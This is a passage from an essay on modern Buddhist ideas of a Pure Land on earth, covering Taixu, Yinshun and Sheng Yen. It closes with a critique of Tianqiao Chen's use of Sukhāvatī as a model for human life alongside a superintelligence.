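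The inhabitants of Sukhāvatī have no jobs. Zamorski describes them as a retinue of practitioners under perpetual instruction, and cites the lay reformer Yang Wenhui (1837–1911), who compared the place to a "gigantic school". Taixu and the others envisioned a Pure Land on earth where people of many occupations cooperate. People there would still have to do work such as sewing clothes, so they would keep some of the occasions for generosity and effort that Vimalakīrti valued in our world.

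Taixu used ideas from the Consciousness-only school, the tradition of Asaṅga and Vasubandhu, to explain how good people could improve their surroundings. In this theory, a person's consciousness contains "seeds", and good seeds ripen into a better environment, which other people share. But he was wary of the miracle in which Śākyamuni uses his toe to reveal that this world is already pure. According to Zamorski, he thought this view was too optimistic because it gives people no reason to reform anything.

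He did not mean his project to replace Sukhāvatī. Charles B. Jones, who translated the 1926 essay into English, argues that readers have misunderstood it and that Taixu does not discourage practice for rebirth in Sukhāvatī. Taixu even suggested that Amitābha's land might be on one of the planets that astronomers observe. But he disliked people hoping for a better next life while neglecting this one. His student Yinshun liked to quote a saying that discipline is the common foundation of all the Buddhist paths and the Pure Land is their common shelter. On this view, the Pure Land protects people while they practise but does not replace their practice.

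Daochuo would have doubted that unawakened people could build such a place, because he believed that human ability had been declining since the Buddha's death. Zamorski argues that the reformers had replaced this belief with the modern idea of progress, in which people deliberately plan a future better than anything they have known. Taixu could have found some support in the Buddha's story about Maitreya's age, in which people reform and the world recovers long before any Buddha appears. The story begins with a king who neglects the poor, which supports Taixu's view that morals alone are not enough and that government and industry matter too.

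Some of the other reformers' versions look less promising for practice. Lin Qiuwu, a young Taiwanese monk influenced by Marxism, read the palaces and jewelled trees of the scriptures as a picture of a society with good housing, transport, hygiene and leisure. Uttarakuru already has most of these comforts. The Japanese priest Shiio Benkyō wanted people to give up their "little ego" and become one with household, country and society. He later took part in "Imperial Way Buddhism", which put the religion at the service of the state. People building a Pure Land on earth can mistake loyalty to a government for selflessness.

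### Yinshun on merit and wisdom

Yinshun (1906–2005) worked out more carefully what a good world can do for the people in it. In a 1951 lecture in Hong Kong, translated into Portuguese as *Novo tratado da Terra Pura* (Yin-shun, 2015), he calls purity the core of the Buddha's teaching and applies it to both living beings and their worlds. He remarks that every being has an environment, as birds have a bird's world and bees have a bee's world.

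Merit, which comes from good deeds, purifies the world, while wisdom purifies body and mind. A person may become an arhat without cultivating merit, but a bodhisattva needs both merit and wisdom, because he has to bring living beings to maturity and also make a land for them. It seems, then, that a society could be generous and well run while its citizens' minds still needed much purifying. The monk who surveyed the Yāma heaven similarly said that discipline makes a person a god but does not bring him to nirvana.

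Yinshun also insists that purity requires compassion as well as freedom from hatred, and wisdom as well as freedom from the passions. By this definition Uttarakuru is not a Pure Land, since its people do no harm but have gained no wisdom.

He was not against beauty. Buddhism had spread through music, painting and fine buildings, and he thought a life of pure intellect was cold and dry. But he warned that living by feeling alone easily makes people heedless, which was Sakka's problem.

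Yinshun wanted Buddhists to focus on human beings rather than gods. *人間佛教建立「人間淨土」之諸問題* (Chen Jianhuang, 2014), a Chinese paper on the unsolved problems of the human-realm Pure Land, quotes him as saying that Buddhists who envy the gods' long lives end up with something close to a religion of gods. Taixu had complained more about a Buddhism of funerals and ghosts. He advised that anyone who wants to die well should live well, and that anyone who wants to be a good ghost should be a good human being.

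### Sheng Yen's modest version

Sheng Yen (1930–2009), who founded the Taiwanese Buddhist organisation Dharma Drum Mountain, studied under several of Taixu's students. According to *Taixu's Legacy*, a chapter of Don Pittman's book on Taixu, he also spent six years alone on retreat in the mountains of southern Taiwan. He promised much less than Lin. In *Thoughts and Vision*, Sheng Yen explains that a Pure Land on earth means using Buddhist ideas to purify people's minds and the Buddhist way of life to purify society, step by step. It does not mean moving a Buddha's land here or reproducing the scenery of the *Amitābha Sutra*.

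Sheng Yen holds that anyone whose mind is pure for a single thought is in a Pure Land for as long as that thought lasts. He takes this from the Chan master Yanshou (904–975), who wrote that a person whose mind accords for one thought is a Buddha for one thought. Sheng Yen also says that if everyone had faith, behaved well and kept the five precepts, wars, massacres and deceit would stop. He would call that society a Pure Land, even though not everyone in it would reach liberation.

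A pure land built on earth does not meet Amitābha's standard, because it does not make everyone in it certain of nirvana, as vow 11 does in Sukhāvatī. Sheng Yen's followers still hope for birth in Sukhāvatī. *Constructing a Modern Pure Land* (Reinke 2014) describes Dharma Drum Mountain's campaigns for "spiritual environmentalism" alongside its groups that recite Amitābha's name and chant for the dying. A speaker in Dharma Drum Mountain's *Chan and Pure Land Are Both Sensible Paths of Dharma Practice* says that people born in the western Pure Land will definitely become enlightened, but that they have to care for people in this world before they get there. The earthly pure land improves conduct and gives more people a chance to meditate, and those who do not finish the path here can still hope to finish it in Sukhāvatī.

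Xingyun, who founded another large Taiwanese order, Foguang Shan, was much more relaxed about comfort. Pittman quotes him as saying that money is neutral, and that having more of it is better as long as it does not make one greedy and helps to spread Buddhism. Critics accused him of preaching a gospel of wealth. His condition about greed is right, but it is hard to meet without the perfumes and waters that keep greed away in Amitābha's land.

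In his paper, Chen Jianhuang raises the further question of whether pure minds would purify the physical environment at all. He cites the monk Huimin, who reads the famous line of the Vimalakīrti scripture as a sequence in which a bodhisattva purifies his own mind, then other beings become pure, and then the land does. Even if this is right, the last step needs explaining. Lin Chaocheng, another scholar Chen cites, thinks Buddhists still need an ethics of land, with duties to keep ecosystems whole. This seems correct, because a polluted river gets cleaner when people stop dumping factory waste in it, and a calm mind helps only if it leads them to stop.

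### Tianqiao Chen's Pure Land

Tianqiao Chen is the founder of Shanda Group and of a research institute that carries his name and his wife's. In Tanka's *Pure Land*, an undated essay on a company website, he asks how people could live alongside a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human being. He proposes that religions have already rehearsed the question. Amitābha, with his limitless light and life, stands in for an all-knowing and all-powerful intelligence, and Sukhāvatī is the society that might form around it. He is using the Pure Land as a model and does not claim to be explaining scripture. His argument goes as follows:

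1. A perfectly smooth world would be dead. Chen compares it to heat death, the state in which a physical system has evened out and nothing further can happen. The Pure Land makes sense only as "Infrastructure for the Evolution of Consciousness", a place where people go on growing.
2. The golden ground is a metaphor for low resistance. Much of our suffering comes from not seeing what others endure, from delayed consequences, from misunderstanding, and from wrongdoers who can hide. In the Pure Land information travels almost without loss, and people see the results of their actions almost at once.
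3. Under these conditions harming others stops paying, because it damages the cooperation on which the offender also depends. Compassion becomes the strategy that survives.
4. Hardship is of two kinds. "Survival noise" is the struggle with hunger, disease, scarcity and fear, and adds very little to growth. "Cognitive entropy" is the effort of exploring the unknown, making beautiful things and working on complex problems, and is what growth feeds on. The superintelligence removes nearly all of the first and keeps the second. It gives each person challenges slightly above his present ability, so that they neither crush nor bore him.
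5. Values in such a place could harden into one unchanging answer. To prevent this, people return to the Sahā world, which supplies surprises and counter-examples. Chen calls the Pure Land the laboratory and the Sahā world the field.
6. The machine thinks better than anyone, so thinking no longer proves that a person exists. Choosing a future and paying for the choice does.

### What the scriptures support

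Chen is right that Sukhāvatī is a place for growth and not only a reward. Andrews, in *Nembutsu in the Chinese Pure Land tradition*, defines a pure land as a realm where all conditions favour spiritual progress, and Yang Wenhui's school follows the same idea. Shinran would have disagreed with Chen, because he thought people become Buddhas on arrival. The scriptures also support taking away hunger, illness and toil, as when Dharmākara supplies clothes at a wish. The twenty-second vow and the last of Tanluan's five gates support the return as well.

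Chen bases his case for the free flow of information on the golden ground, but vows 5 to 9 are better evidence. The faculties Dharmākara promises in these vows, such as knowledge of other minds, cover most of the frictions Chen lists.

In Chen's Pure Land, consequences work essentially like karma without the delay, and every harm leads back to the person who did it. The system has no obvious place for forgiveness. Amitābha's vows work in almost the opposite way, since even a dying murderer who calls on him escapes most of the consequences he has earned.

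The claim that compassion would win is also doubtful. Suppose that someone in a network of a million people gains 10 units by an act that makes the whole network lose 100. His own share of the loss is 0.0001, so he still gains from the harm. Chen could reply that everybody would see what the person had done and refuse to deal with him. That is plausible among equals, but the superintelligence has little need of anyone's cooperation. Chen simply assumes that its goal is the long-term growth of consciousness.

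The *Larger Sutra* offers an answer. Dharmākara makes his vows and practises for innumerable kalpas before he acquires a Buddha's powers, so his good will precedes his power and causes it. Chen comes closer to this elsewhere. *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports his view that people should build human will, memory and moral weight into machine intelligence. In another essay Chen writes that "Only a God that understands bleeding understands how not to hurt". This explains where the kindness would come from, but it is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of what hunger and fear can teach.

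### Challenges, choices and falling back

The Buddhist heavens are a warning about the fourth step. Chen expects people who no longer struggle to survive to put almost all their energy into higher things. The gods of the Thirty-Three have almost no such struggle, and they spend their energy on the pleasures of their park. The people of Uttarakuru have even less to worry about, and they use their freedom only to sing and bathe. Chen concedes that freedom from want "does not automatically generate meaning", and he evidently intends his calibrated challenges to supply it.

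These challenges are Chen's own addition. The nearest thing in the scriptures is the water in Sukhāvatī, whose ripples let each bather hear the teaching he wants, but that teaching isn't meant to be difficult. Tanluan thought that progress there was largely unforced. Chen calls his method "curriculum learning", a machine learning term for training a system on easy examples before hard ones. It may well be good teaching, but a person, unlike a machine, can decline to study what the trainer chooses. In Tuṣita, Asaṅga's pupil Buddhasiṃha was preoccupied with the goddesses even though Maitreya was teaching nearby. Sukhāvatī's surroundings are supposed to remove the attachment that would keep someone away from the teaching. Chen's superintelligence removes hunger and fear, but he does not say what it does about craving.

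Chen also changes the purpose of the return. Tanluan's bodhisattvas go back to rescue people who are suffering, whereas Chen's inhabitants go back so that the Pure Land does not stagnate. He says little about the people who live in the Sahā world all the time. If the machine can abolish hunger in the Pure Land, why does it leave any in the Sahā world? Samudrareṇu, who chose the worst world, wanted his relics to end famine there.

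Chen's proposal drops non-retrogression altogether. This may follow from the design, because nobody can be certain of reaching a goal that has to stay open. The vows guarantee that people in Sukhāvatī will reach Buddhahood, whereas Chen treats a single settled answer as the main danger. He says that people must bear the consequences of their choices, but also that the superintelligence takes on the risks and costs of growth. Perhaps he means that it protects them from starving but not from choosing badly. In that case someone could go on choosing badly for a very long time, as most gods do.

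The missing guarantee matters most for those who go back. A bodhisattva who leaves Sukhāvatī for a harsher world can no longer fall into the lower births or lose the path. Daochuo advised beginners to wait for this security before returning. Chen does not name any stage that a person must reach first.
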